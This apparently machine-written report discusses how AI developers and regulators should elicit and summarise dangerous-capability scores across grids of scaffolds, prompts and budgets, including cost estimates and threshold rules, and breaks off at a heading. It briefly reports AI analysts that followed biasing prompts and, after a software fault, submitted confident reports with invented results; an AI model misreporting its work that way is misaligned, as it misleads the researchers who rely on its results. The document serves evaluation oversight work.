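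The auditor removed 57 percent of the runs under the p-hacking prompt and 23 percent under the neutral one. It caught many of the worst analyses but couldn't remove the bias, because each remaining analysis was acceptable on its own. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the analysts. Two of the researchers checked a sample of its verdicts by hand and found no major disagreements.

Bertran and colleagues argue that a single favourable analysis is weak evidence when anyone can generate hundreds, so researchers should report the whole distribution and show how it changes with the model and the prompt. Their results support this, but they also show that the distribution depends on the choices of whoever generates it. Two of the five prompts told the agents to look for support, and the overall share of positive findings would have been lower without those two prompts. Readers can see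 this only because the paper reports results for each prompt separately and prints the prompts in full.

AI agents could bias elicitation in the same way. If a developer uses them to write scaffolds and prompts for a capability test, an instruction such as "this model probably can't do the task" might lead the agents to stop early. Bertran and colleagues tested for this kind of bias in data analysis, but nobody has tested for it directly in elicitation. Until somebody does, evaluators should publish the instructions they give to such agents along with the grid.

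### How the alternatives compare

The table compares four ways to report a capability score. The preregistered versions assume a time-stamped plan like those in PREP-Eval.

| Manipulation | Preregistered fixed protocol | Grid chosen after seeing scores | Preregistered grid | Grid set by a third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing only a convenient score | Prevented, unless the developer tested privately first | Prevented inside the grid, but the developer can choose a convenient grid | Prevented, unless the developer tested privately first | Prevented |
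| Padding with weak configurations | Impossible, since there is only one | Easy | Possible, but visible in the plan | Prevented |
| Leaving out strong configurations | Easy, since one weak configuration is enough | Easy | Possible, but reviewers can object to the plan | Prevented for options the third party knows about |
| Low effort inside a configuration | Possible, with one configuration to check | Possible, with many to check | Possible, with many to check | Possible if the developer does the runs |
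| Dropping inconvenient runs | Possible without full logs | Possible without full logs | Possible without full logs | Possible if the developer does the runs and keeps the logs |

A grid that the developer chooses after seeing the scores is the weakest of the four, and it can be worse than a fixed protocol because it looks thorough. Its highest score is still informative, since a developer that wants to look safe has no reason to exaggerate it. If the developer reports a 50 percent success rate in one configuration, the model can reach about 50 percent, regardless of how the developer chose the rest of the grid.

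Having a third party set the grid solves most of the selection problems, but the third party may know less than the developer about what suits the model. ARC Prize had no reason to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol, but its official harness did. A developer that prefers a low score would have no reason to point out such a flaw.

### The case for the fixed protocol

A fixed protocol makes manipulation easier to spot. A reviewer can read its one configuration in full, try the scaffold and see whether the budget is too small. Checking 72 configurations as carefully would take 72 times as long, so most would get only a glance. Weak elicitation is also more obvious in a single configuration. If a registered plan specifies a bare prompt, no tools and one attempt, a reviewer will probably ask why the evaluator didn't try harder, but could easily overlook the same bare prompt as one row among ten in a specification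 curve.

Testing a single configuration also lets the evaluator concentrate its effort. A team with 360 hours for elicitation can spend all of them on one configuration or 10 hours on each of 36. If high scores depend on patient debugging, the single configuration could easily beat the best of the 36. An outside body could leave a developer very little to manipulate by choosing the configuration itself, requiring a minimum amount of elicitation on practice tasks, and reserving other tasks for the final score.

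The advantage depends on reviewers being able to recognise a weak configuration. That is easy when the plan gives the model no tools, but much harder when two scaffolds both look professional and one suits the new model badly. A fixed protocol gives reviewers nothing to compare the result with, whereas a grid that includes the same configuration shows how it scored against the alternatives. The grid's highest score can't be lower than the fixed protocol's if the evaluator puts the same work into the shared configuration. But a developer under pressure to look safe could use the extra work of running a grid as an excuse to set up every configuration badly.

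### Three safeguards

The evaluator should publish the rule it used to choose configurations, as well as the list of them. A rule might admit the developer's own product scaffold, the five most downloaded public scaffolds on a given date, and every token budget from 1 million upwards in doublings until the score stops rising or a run costs more than $100. Outsiders can then check whether anything is missing, which they can't do from the list alone. The rule should include the test for admitting a configuration, with the estimand and the type of attacker, because an unstated estimand can change the result a lot, as the technology and well-being dispute shows. It should also name the headline summary in advance. If that summary is the highest score, confirmed on new tasks, padding the grid with weak configurations won't lower it.

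Evaluators should log every run, numbering it when it starts and recording how it ended, including crashes, exclusions and restarts. A missing number then shows that someone removed a run. The evaluator can report each configuration's exclusion rate, as Bertran and colleagues did for each model and prompt, and give the score with and without the excluded runs. The log needs full transcripts as well as scores. In Bertran and colleagues' early trials, a software fault kept some AI analysts from opening the data files, and they submitted confident reports with invented results, which only the transcripts could show.

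Logs have a serious weakness because a developer can run tests elsewhere and never record them. An outside body can partly fix this by hosting the tests on its own computers. A rule like Arena's for public models, which requires every test that starts to be finished and its score published, covers the rest of the official process. Neither measure reveals what the developer tried privately before the official test began.

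**Adding configurations.** A strict preregistered grid would rule out adaptive elicitation, as a strictly fixed protocol does. Evaluators should be able to add a configuration at any time, but not remove one, if they mark it as an addition, give the reason and plot it in a different colour. Shares and medians should come only from the original grid, so that nobody can shift them by adding configurations later. The highest score should include the additions, since an attacker could use a configuration regardless of when the evaluator added it. If an addition gives the highest score, the evaluator should confirm it on new tasks, as with any other top-scoring configuration.

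## What does a full grid cost, and how can it be made cheaper?

A few options for each setting multiply into a large grid. Six prompts, four scaffolds, three reasoning settings, three temperatures and a choice between the released model and a fine-tuned one make 6 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 432 configurations. Testing each on 100 tasks, with five runs per task, takes 216,000 runs.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of AI agents. The runs covered nine models and nine benchmarks and cost an average of about $1.84 each. At that rough price, the grid costs about $400,000 for one model on one benchmark.

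The real cost could be ten times lower or more than ten times higher. HAL's most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.1, cost $15 per million input tokens, and its cheapest, Gemini 2.0 Flash, cost $0.10. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) breaks HAL's costs down by benchmark. The table shows some of those costs multiplied by 216,000 runs.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Median cost per task | Grid at the median | Highest cost per task | Grid at the highest |
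|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | Solves competitive programming problems | $0.18 | $39,000 | $0.90 | $194,000 |
| TAU-bench Airline | Handles airline customer service | $0.44 | $95,000 | $3.61 | $780,000 |
| GAIA | Answers questions that need web research | $0.85 | $184,000 | $17.14 | $3.7 million |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces the results of research papers | $1.47 | $318,000 | $11.33 | $2.4 million |
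| SWE-bench Verified (50 tasks) | Fixes real software bugs | $3.26 | $704,000 | $32.00 | $6.9 million |

These costs are for 2025 models at 2025 prices, and the runs were short, averaging roughly 115,000 tokens each (HAL's logs contain about 2.5 billion in total). UK AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens on hacking tasks cost about $10 each. At that price, the grid would cost $2.2 million.

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, estimates that running everything in HAL eight times would cost about $320,000. Those runs would cover nine models on nine benchmarks, with at most two scaffolds per benchmark. The 432-configuration grid costs more and covers only one model on one benchmark.

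The same article describes a project called Exgentic, which ran a $22,000 sweep of agent configurations. It found a 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks and identified the scaffold as a main cause. An average price is therefore a poor basis for a budget. If three scaffolds cost $1 a run and a fourth costs $33, the fourth accounts for 92 percent of the cost of running each once.

A high price doesn't mean strong elicitation either. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, one scaffold with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40 percent for $1,577, while another with GPT-5 scored 42 percent for $171. Kapoor and colleagues also found that more reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their runs. An evaluator who kept only the expensive configurations could easily drop the one that scores highest.

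### Days before a release

Evaluators often have to finish before a release date, so time can matter more than money. If runs average 30 minutes each and 500 go in parallel, 216,000 runs take nine days. HAL's software cut its evaluations from weeks to hours by spreading tasks over hundreds of virtual machines.

Extra machines can't shorten a single long run. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that 3.3 hours on TerminalBench corresponds to about 7.3 million tokens. At that pace, a run of 50 million tokens takes almost a day. An evaluator who wants to inspect the results, fix a scaffold and rerun the evaluation needs several days in a row.

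Fixing a faulty scaffold after a full run can be expensive. Kapoor and colleagues found data leakage in one of their scaffolds only after paying for its runs, and had to discard the results. In the 432-configuration grid, one scaffold accounts for 108 configurations and about $99,000. Running each scaffold on a few tasks first and reading the transcripts is an inexpensive way to look for such problems.

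### Tests that are too expensive for a grid

Some tests are too expensive to run even 72 times. PaperBench, which asks an agent to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500 per evaluation, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. Running each configuration in a 72-configuration grid once would cost about $684,000. MLE-bench gives an agent 24 hours for each of 75 machine-learning competitions, so one pass takes 1,800 GPU-hours. Both benchmarks test skills that matter for automated AI research, one of the dangerous capabilities in developers' safety frameworks.

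Trials with human participants are harder still. Suppose 30 percent of novices can complete a laboratory task without the model, and the evaluator wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 50 percent with it. The standard formula for the size of each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

which gives about 90 people. One group with the model and one without makes 180 volunteers. Seventy-two configurations and a shared control group would need about 6,600, and nobody can take part twice, because people learn from the task.

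The practical approach is to run the grid on automated tests and take only the best one or two configurations into the human trial. This could pick the wrong configuration, because the agent that does best alone may not be the best at teaching a novice.

### Reading smaller budgets off one long run

The compute budget is the only dimension an evaluator can add without adding runs, because one long run also gives the score at every smaller budget, as in McFadyen and colleagues' curves.

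Suppose an evaluator runs a hacking task five times with a limit of 50 million tokens. Four runs succeed, after 3, 8, 20 and 45 million tokens, and the fifth fails. The same runs give a success rate of 20 percent at a budget of 5 million tokens, 40 percent at 10 million, 60 percent at 25 million and 80 percent at 50 million. Scoring each of the 432 configurations at six budgets would make 2,592 configurations, but the evaluator would still need only 216,000 runs.

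The evaluator still has to run the model at the largest budget. If each budget is double the one before, the largest accounts for about half of all the tokens that separate runs would use, so taking the smaller-budget scores from the longest runs saves at most about half. Because the scores at different budgets then come from the same runs, a lucky early success also raises the score at every larger budget.

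This works only if the model doesn't adjust its pace to a stated token budget. A model told it has 50 million tokens may use the first 10 million to explore, while one told it has 5 million may go straight to the most promising attack. The first 5 million tokens of the long run would then understate what the model can do with a limit of 5 million. Scaffolds can cause the same problem, for example by reserving a fixed share of the budget for planning. The evaluator can withhold the limit from the model, or rerun a few tasks with a real limit of 5 million and check whether the results match the curve.

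Reasoning effort doesn't qualify, because it changes how the model works from the first step. High and low effort need separate runs.

McFadyen and colleagues also placed other people's results on their curves. SWE-Bench Pro evaluations usually stop after 50 to 250 turns, which they converted to a range of 473,000 to 16 million tokens. Evaluators could compare more scores this way if publishers stated their limits, but 42 of the 61 sources in the team's survey gave no token budget.

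### Running a fraction of the grid

A grid can use fewer repeats per task because every option appears in many configurations. With one run per task instead of five, the 432 configurations cost about $80,000, and each temperature still gets 14,400 runs. But the evaluator can no longer measure how reliably each configuration solves a given task, and the highest score becomes noisier.

A fractional factorial design goes further and leaves out most of the configurations. Industrial and agricultural researchers have used such designs for decades. The evaluator picks a subset in which every option appears equally often with every option on the other dimensions. For example, three choices with two options each make eight configurations, and these four are a balanced half:

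| Scaffold | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| strong | best | yes | 58% |
| strong | plain | no | 46% |
| simple | best | no | 35% |
| simple | plain | yes | 37% |

The scores start from 30 percent and add the effects from the invented 36-configuration grid: 16 points for the strong scaffold, 5 for the best prompt and 7 for fine-tuning. The fraction recovers all three effects. The two strong-scaffold scores average 52 percent and the two simple-scaffold scores average 36 percent, a difference of 16 points. The same calculation gives 5 points for the prompt and 7 for fine-tuning.

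Now suppose fine-tuning also teaches the model to use the strong scaffold, which adds another 10 points when both are present. Only the top score changes, to 68 percent. The estimated effect of the prompt doubles to 10 points, although its true effect is unchanged. Statisticians call this aliasing. The prompt's effect can't be separated from the interaction between the scaffold and fine-tuning, because in these four rows the best prompt appears only when both are at their stronger option or both are at their weaker one.

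An evaluator who happened to run the other four configurations would get 51, 63, 42 and 30 percent. The prompt would seem to have no effect, and the evaluator would never run the configuration that scores 68 percent.

For the 432-configuration grid, estimating the average effect of every option takes at least 14 configurations, or about $13,000 with 100 tasks and five repeats. Also estimating every interaction between two dimensions takes at least 77 configurations, or about $71,000. The smaller design is risky for AI models because interactions between dimensions can be large. For GPT-6 Astra, changing the reasoning effort moved the ARC-AGI-3 score by 45 points in one harness and by 3 in the other.

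Running a fraction of the grid is a good way to find out which dimensions matter, but a poor way to find the highest score. An evaluator who needs that score can use the results to predict the best configurations and then run those.

### Estimating many prompts from a few answers

PromptEval is a method for estimating how a model would score under hundreds of prompts while running only a small sample of prompt and question pairs. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, borrow a model from educational testing:

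P(correct answer with prompt i on question j) = σ(θᵢ − βⱼ)

Here σ is the logistic function, θᵢ measures how well the prompt works and βⱼ how hard the question is. A prompt with θ = 0.5 gives a 73 percent chance of success on an easy question with β = −0.5 and a 27 percent chance on a hard one with β = 1.5. Each answer helps estimate both θᵢ and βⱼ, and the fitted model predicts the results for pairs that nobody ran. Better versions of the method also use each prompt's wording or format, so that results from one prompt improve the estimates for similar ones.

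The sampling rule also matters, because a purely random sample would leave some prompts with almost no data. PromptEval therefore always picks the prompt with the fewest answers so far, then a question that has been paired with few prompts.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on 15 open models with 100 prompt templates on MMLU, and on two other benchmarks with 136 to 259 prompts per task. Because they had results for every prompt-question pair, they could measure the average gap between the estimated and true percentiles. Even the simplest version did much better than averaging each prompt's few answers. With 200 answers, about 1 percent of the possible pairs, it estimated the median prompt accurately. Estimating the wider distribution took two to four times as many answers as testing a single prompt.

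PromptEval usually needed more answers to estimate extreme percentiles. Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt engineer could achieve, so PromptEval's estimates from a small sample are least accurate in the part of the distribution that matters most for misuse.

The method also assumes that a better prompt helps on every question. That is reasonable for paraphrases, but a scaffold with a web browser may solve every task that needs browsing and change nothing on the rest. PromptEval would estimate this as a small gain on every task. A grid with four scaffolds also gives its statistical model much less data to learn from than one with 100 prompts.

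PromptEval therefore saves money on prompt variation, the dimension that matters least in strong recent models. Even if it cut the cost of six prompts to that of two, the 432-configuration grid would still cost about $130,000.

### Screening in rounds

Coarse-to-fine screening tests everything with a little compute, then uses the rest on the leaders. It has worked well on ordinary question-and-answer tests. HELM is Stanford's large suite of language-model tests. A version called Flash-HELM starts with evaluations that use little compute and gives only the top models a thorough one. In the research behind it, 100 to 200 times less compute gave nearly the same ranking of models.

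An evaluator could screen the 432 configurations in three rounds, with new tasks in each:

| Round | Configurations | Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 432 | 20 | 1 | 8,640 |
| 2 | Best 40 | 30 | 2 | 2,400 |
| 3 | Best 5 | 50 | 5 | 1,250 |

The total is 12,290 runs, or about $23,000 at HAL's average price. That is nearly 18 times cheaper than the full grid.

Screening is weakest when the model rarely succeeds, which is common in tests of dangerous capabilities. A configuration that solves 5 percent of tasks has a 36 percent chance of solving none of the 20 in the first round, which would make it look the same as one that can't do the tasks at all. If most configurations score zero, the evaluator should use more tasks in the first round or score partial progress, as UK AISI does for its 32-step simulated attack.

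Screening with short runs is also risky, because some configurations pull ahead only after many tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed number of tokens into ten short runs, the short runs overtook a single long one at about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench, but only at 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Evaluators testing agents should therefore use fewer tasks and keep the full token budget for each run.

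The 12,290 runs don't produce a specification curve. The first round covers every configuration, but too imprecisely to place any single one on the curve, since a score of 40 percent on 20 tasks has a standard error of 11 percentage points. The last round measures only five configurations. An evaluator can take the median from the first round and the highest score from the last. The evaluator should write down the rule for dropping configurations before starting.

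### Dropping uninformative tasks

A task that every agent solves, or that none does, doesn't help rank them. Ndzomga therefore keeps only tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier agents solved. The justification is that the information in a yes-or-no result is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, and this is highest at 50 percent.

On seven agent benchmarks, the filter removed 44 to 70 percent of the tasks, which makes testing 1.8 to 3.3 times cheaper. The typical cost of testing one agent on six of those benchmarks falls from about $720 to $280. Static benchmarks can be cut much further, and one method shrank MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2 percent. Agent benchmarks have less room for cuts because they start with only dozens or hundreds of tasks, and each task is a long run whose result can vary a lot by chance.

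Small task sets preserve rankings much better than scores. Ndzomga used the best selection method for each benchmark and found that the rank correlation with the full benchmark stayed between 0.90 and 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. R², which measures how well the small set predicts the full score, was 0.90 when agents with the same scaffolds could inform the choice of tasks, but only 0.65 for scaffolds that had played no part in that choice.

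Filtering out a benchmark's easiest and hardest tasks can change whether a model crosses a capability threshold. Suppose a benchmark has 40 easy tasks, 40 medium-difficulty tasks and 20 that no earlier agent solved, and a model solves all the easy tasks and half of the medium ones. It scores 60 percent on the full benchmark and 50 percent on the filtered one, so it would cross a 55 percent threshold only on the full benchmark. The filter would also remove the 20 hardest tasks, where a dangerous new ability would show up first. Ndzomga advises against the method when the purpose is to claim an absolute level of capability.

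The filter also relies on past results, so evaluators must first run five to ten agents on the full benchmark, and closer to fifteen for stable results. Only four of the 65 tasks in SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, were suitable, and hazardous tests that most models fail will often have similarly few. Within a grid, the filter is most useful in the middle rounds of screening, when the evaluator only needs to know which configurations are ahead.

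### Letting AI agents run the experiments

Setting up and debugging 432 configurations also takes a lot of staff time. Before HAL, preparing a single benchmark could take a person a week. Researchers have started to build AI agents that propose a change to an evaluation, run it with and without the change, and compare the transcripts. A careful experiment also tests a placebo, such as a neutral sentence of the same length, to check that the model is responding to the content of the change and not just to a longer prompt.

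These systems save labour but not compute, and may increase compute use by making it easy to run one more variation. They can also fail silently. If an agent's script gets one character wrong when replacing a sentence in the prompt, the software may run the original prompt under the new label, and the evaluator would then conclude that the change had no effect. Bertran and colleagues' AI analysts tended to find what they were instructed to look for, so a person should at least check that each configuration ran as labelled and read a sample of the transcripts.

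### Who can pay

A frontier model can cost $50 million to $100 million to train, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. A $400,000 grid adds less than 1 percent to that, and a developer running its own model pays less than the list price. For a university group, $400,000 may exceed the whole project budget. The article warns that money now limits academics, AI safety institutes and journalists before technical skill does, which leaves reliable testing to the companies that build the models. HAL has paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability.

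Full grids are therefore realistic mainly for developers, who also have the strongest interest in the result. Outsiders can still check them for much less. Suppose a developer publishes scores for all 432 configurations and a tenth of the scores are false. An auditor who spends about $27,000 to rerun 29 configurations chosen at random has a 95 percent chance of including at least one with a false score. The auditor needs the same access as the developer, including the fine-tuned model. Rerunning a configuration doesn't show whether the developer set up its scaffold badly, so the auditor should also spend part of the budget trying to beat the highest published score.

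Developers could also publish the result of every run on every task, which costs almost nothing once the runs are complete. Ndzomga recommends a single file with one row for each agent and task, and could do the filtering study only because HAL and Terminal-Bench release results in that detail. For hazardous tests, developers could replace the task descriptions with numbers. Without paying for any runs, outsiders could then recalculate the curve, resample the tasks and look for configurations that succeed on tasks where all the others fail.

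## How would a regulator read a distribution of scores?

Suppose a developer gives a regulator the scores of all 36 configurations in the invented grid, which range from 24 to 58 percent. The regulator still has to decide whether the model has crossed the 50 percent capability threshold, and the main rules and guidelines on AI testing don't explain how to make that decision from 36 scores.

### What current rules ask for

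The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains some of the most detailed official requirements. It applies to developers of the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission's page about the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta isn't on the list.

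Several provisions affect how developers test models and report scores:

- **Elicitation.** Developers must use state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by adapting compute, scaffolds, tools, prompts and fine-tuning. They must at least match the elicitation abilities of the malicious actors in their risk scenarios, and the scaffolds and tools they expect in ordinary use.
- **Safety margin.** Developers must define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities. When they judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must add a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, among other things.
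- **Reporting.** Before release, developers must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report with "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". It must describe how they elicited the model and how scores compare across evaluation settings.
- **Samples.** The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more.

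These provisions come close to requiring a grid. A developer that ran all 36 configurations would probably have to report all 36 scores, since they all bear on the risk. But the reporting requirement covers only the tests a developer chose to run, so a developer that ran only two could meet it by comparing those two. The elicitation requirement is the only check on such limited testing, and it depends on what counts as state of the art.

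The Code's glossary also suggests re-running evaluations under different conditions, "including varying individual parts", as one way to show that results are sound. Varying one part at a time would miss interactions, such as the one between harness and reasoning effort in GPT-6 Astra's scores. The Code lets developers express a risk estimate as a probability distribution, but that provision covers the probability and severity of harm, not the spread of scores across configurations.

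Guidance in North America is voluntary and more general. NIST's draft on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, covers setting objectives, choosing benchmarks, running tests, and analysing and reporting results. A companion publication, AI 800-3, covers statistics. Its main distinction is between benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which is its expected performance on the wider population of similar questions (Jamison, 2026, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*). NIST tested its statistical models on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks. The distinction helps a regulator judge how far a score depends on which questions the evaluator picked, but not how far it depends on the configuration.

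*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's federal department for innovation and industry (ISED), proposes that evaluators report at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, and the limits on interpreting the result, including statistical uncertainty. The best-practice document from NAAIMES, the international testing network, does not cover the interpretation of results.

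Governments are also commissioning their own tests. NIST's AI centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, models generally answer about 50 percent correctly and the best about 67 percent. Keeping the questions private stops developers from training on them, but it doesn't show whether a better scaffold would raise the top score from 67 percent to 80.

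State laws have focused on disclosure and audits. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators took part. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. An auditor checking a developer against its own framework can enforce a rule for reading scores only if the framework contains one.

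Developers' reports describe elicitation in varying detail. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared the documentation of eight models with the Code's elicitation requirement. Newer models have since replaced most of the eight. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the comparison notes flexible token limits in hacking tests and pass@5 results in some tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A pass@5 result shows that the developer allowed repeated attempts, but it is only one point on the compute dimension.

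None of these rules or guidelines asks for a distribution of scores over a declared grid, or gives a method for reading one.

### Four rules, different verdicts

A regulator could read the invented grid in at least four ways. The first three need only the scores, but the fourth also needs an attacker's budget. Suppose one attempt at a target costs $10 and "repeated attempts" means ten attempts, or $100. Suppose also that the model's weights are private and the developer doesn't offer fine-tuning, so a skilled individual can use only the 18 configurations without it.

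| Rule | Result | Verdict at a 50 percent threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 58% | Over |
| Median score | 40.5% | Under |
| Share of configurations at or above the threshold | 6 of 36 (17%) | Over if the rule allows 10 percent, under if it allows half |
| Highest score for a skilled individual who spends $50 per target | 45% | Under |
| Highest score for a skilled individual who spends $100 per target | 51% | Over |

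The model and its 36 scores are the same in every row. A developer that wants to release the model can point to the median, and a critic can point to the maximum. If they choose their rules after seeing the scores, the grid still allows cherry-picking, but of summaries instead of configurations.

The rules also measure different things. The median describes a typical entry in the evaluator's list, which no one in particular needs to know. The highest score, once the evaluator has confirmed it on new tasks to remove the effect of luck, describes what somebody with access to every option could do. The highest score within a budget describes what a particular kind of attacker could do, which is usually what matters for a misuse threshold, but it requires a threat-actor profile.

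The Code already contains a profile with a budget, in its provisions against the theft of model weights. There, "non-state external threats" means attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A regulator could also use this profile for elicitation. Such a group could easily afford $100 per target and could build scaffolds that aren't in the grid, so even the 58 percent could be too low for them.

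The choice of rule matters as much when a developer compares two models. Under the Code, a developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than one that already passed, and then skip outside evaluation. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the old one on light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible or immaterial differences. Suppose a new model scores 6 points higher than the old one in every configuration with the strong scaffold, and 6 points lower in all the others. Its median falls from 40.5 to 35.5 percent, while its highest score rises from 58 to 64. The new model looks safer by the median even though it is more useful to an attacker.

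### The margin and the burden of proof

Even with an agreed summary of the scores, the regulator still has to decide how close to the threshold is too close. The Code requires a safety margin but leaves developers to choose and justify its size. With a margin of 10 points, the developer has to act at 40 percent instead of 50. Every reading in the table, including the median, then puts the model over the line, and 20 of the 36 configurations reach it. With a margin of 5 points, the line is 45 percent. The median is under again, but the person who spends $50 per target reaches the line exactly.

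The regulator also has to decide who has the burden of proof, because that determines the verdict here. The 51 percent score comes from 200 tasks, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 44 to 58 percent. Because that interval includes the 50 percent threshold, the verdict would go against a regulator who had to prove that the model is over the threshold, or a developer who had to prove that it is under.

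The choice also affects how much testing a developer does. If the developer must show that the upper end of the interval is below 50 percent, more testing helps it, because it needs a score of about 43 percent or less on 200 tasks but just under 47 percent is enough on 1,000. If the regulator carries the burden, a small, noisy test protects the developer, because almost no result could prove that the model is over 50 percent. Under the Code, a developer may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, which puts the burden on the developer but also leaves the determination to it.

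A complete rule for the invented grid might read as follows:

*The model crosses the threshold if any configuration available to a skilled individual spending up to $100 per target scores 45 percent or more. The evaluator chooses the best such configuration on one set of tasks and confirms its score on another, and counts cheating as failure.*

This rule fixes the actor, the summary, the margin and the scoring. If the 51 percent holds up on new tasks, the model crosses the threshold. Someone could reasonably object to the $100 or the 5-point margin, but would have to do so before seeing the results.

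Developers could put such a rule in the safety framework they write under the Code. The framework must describe how they will judge whether risks are acceptable, and they must give the AI Office an unredacted copy. When they change it, they must log what changed and why, so a switch from the maximum to the median would be recorded. The deadline is a weakness, because a developer may confirm its framework as late as two weeks before release, when it may have had scores for months. The developer would need to send the regulator the rule before the main tests begin.

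### Why 6 of 36 isn't a 17 percent chance

The share of configurations is the easiest summary to misread. Six of 36 is 17 percent, so an official might conclude that there is a 17 percent chance that the model is dangerous, or that 17 percent of attackers would succeed. In a 2022 survey of how researchers display multiverse analyses, Hall and colleagues warned of this "illusion of probability", in which readers assume that the height of a bar in a distribution shows how likely a result is.

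A share is a probability only if someone drew the cases at random from the population that matters. An evaluator chose three scaffolds, three prompts and two options on each of two other dimensions, then combined them into 36 configurations, so the 17 percent describes only those configurations.

Attackers don't choose evenly from the list either. If all of them used the strong scaffold and spread themselves evenly over the other options, 5 in 12 (42 percent) would have a configuration that reaches the threshold, but none would if they all used the simple scaffold. If one attacker found the best configuration and posted it online, nearly all of them might soon have it. The grid is therefore compatible with any share of attackers from 0 to 100 percent. The 62 percent chance that an attacker finds a threshold-reaching configuration in five tries holds only for someone who picks at random from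 these 36.

Within a single configuration, if the 200 tasks resemble a random sample of hacking tasks, the evaluator can estimate the probability that the model would score at least 50 percent on a much larger set of similar tasks. That probability is roughly 99 percent for the configuration that scored 58 percent, about 61 percent for the one that scored 51 percent, and less than one in a million for the fixed protocol, which scored 34 percent. These figures reflect chance variation in tasks and answers. A larger test would reduce that uncertainty, but not the uncertainty about which configuration an attacker will use.

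Averaging the 36 probabilities gives about 17 percent, almost exactly the share of configurations over the threshold. Like the share, the average treats every configuration as equally likely, which nobody has any reason to believe. It looks more scientific because each term is a proper probability.

### Reading the grid as a list of possibilities

The alternative is the possibility reading that Hall and colleagues proposed. Under this reading, one justified configuration that scores above the threshold is enough to show that an actor who can set up that configuration could exceed the threshold.

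Possibility theory, which the mathematician Lotfi Zadeh proposed in 1978, allows degrees. Give each configuration c a number π(c) between 0 and 1 for how plausible it is that the actor could arrange it. The possibility that the actor reaches the threshold T is then

Π = the largest π(c) among the configurations where S(c) ≥ T

Suppose an expert panel gives 0.9 to the strong scaffold with the best prompt and repeated attempts, because all three are public or cheap. It gives 0.2 to every fine-tuned configuration, because the attacker would first have to steal the weights. Of the six configurations over the threshold, five have a value of 0.2 and one has 0.9, so Π, the highest of these values, is 0.9. Adding weak configurations or near-copies of strong ones to the grid leaves Π unchanged.

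The numbers are judgements, not frequencies, and needn't add up to 1. A value of 0.9 doesn't mean that nine attackers in ten will succeed. It also doesn't measure how many people would try, so a regulator choosing between two risks still needs other evidence, such as police or intelligence assessments. Because one configuration is enough to make a result possible, one absurd configuration can distort the whole reading, so the test for admitting configurations matters even more here than it does for a median.

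### Plots that keep the two uncertainties apart

Most multiverse plots make the illusion hard to avoid. A histogram of 36 scores looks like a bell curve, and readers have learned to treat the middle of a bell curve as the most likely value. A specification curve is a little better because it shows individual results, but its horizontal axis is only their rank, so the fraction of the axis where the curve lies above the threshold is the share of scores above the threshold.

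*IPMAN* (2026) aims to design a static plot that works for large multiverses, shows which combinations of choices matter, and doesn't make the illusion worse. *Boba* (2020), a tool for building multiverse analyses, has a partly different aim. It is meant to show readers the combined uncertainty from sampling and analysis decisions, so they can judge the overall reliability of an effect. That can make sense if every specification estimates the same effect. But a regulator applying a capability threshold needs to distinguish the two sources of uncertainty, and combining them would hide the difference.

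One solution is to plot each configuration's score against its cost to an attacker. Each configuration is a dot with a vertical error bar for sampling uncertainty, and a line connects the highest score available at each price. For the skilled individual without fine-tuning, the line would start at 45 percent for $10 per target and step up to 51 percent at $100. A regulator finds the actor's budget on the horizontal axis and reads the score off the line. The steps show how much a larger budget raises the score, and the number of dots at any height has no meaning.

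Another option is to draw 36 thin curves, one per configuration, instead of a single thick one. Each curve shows the probability that the model's score on similar tasks would exceed any given level under that configuration. The curves are not averaged, and the regulator looks at the outermost one whose configuration the actor could reach.

### What nuclear regulators do with many runs

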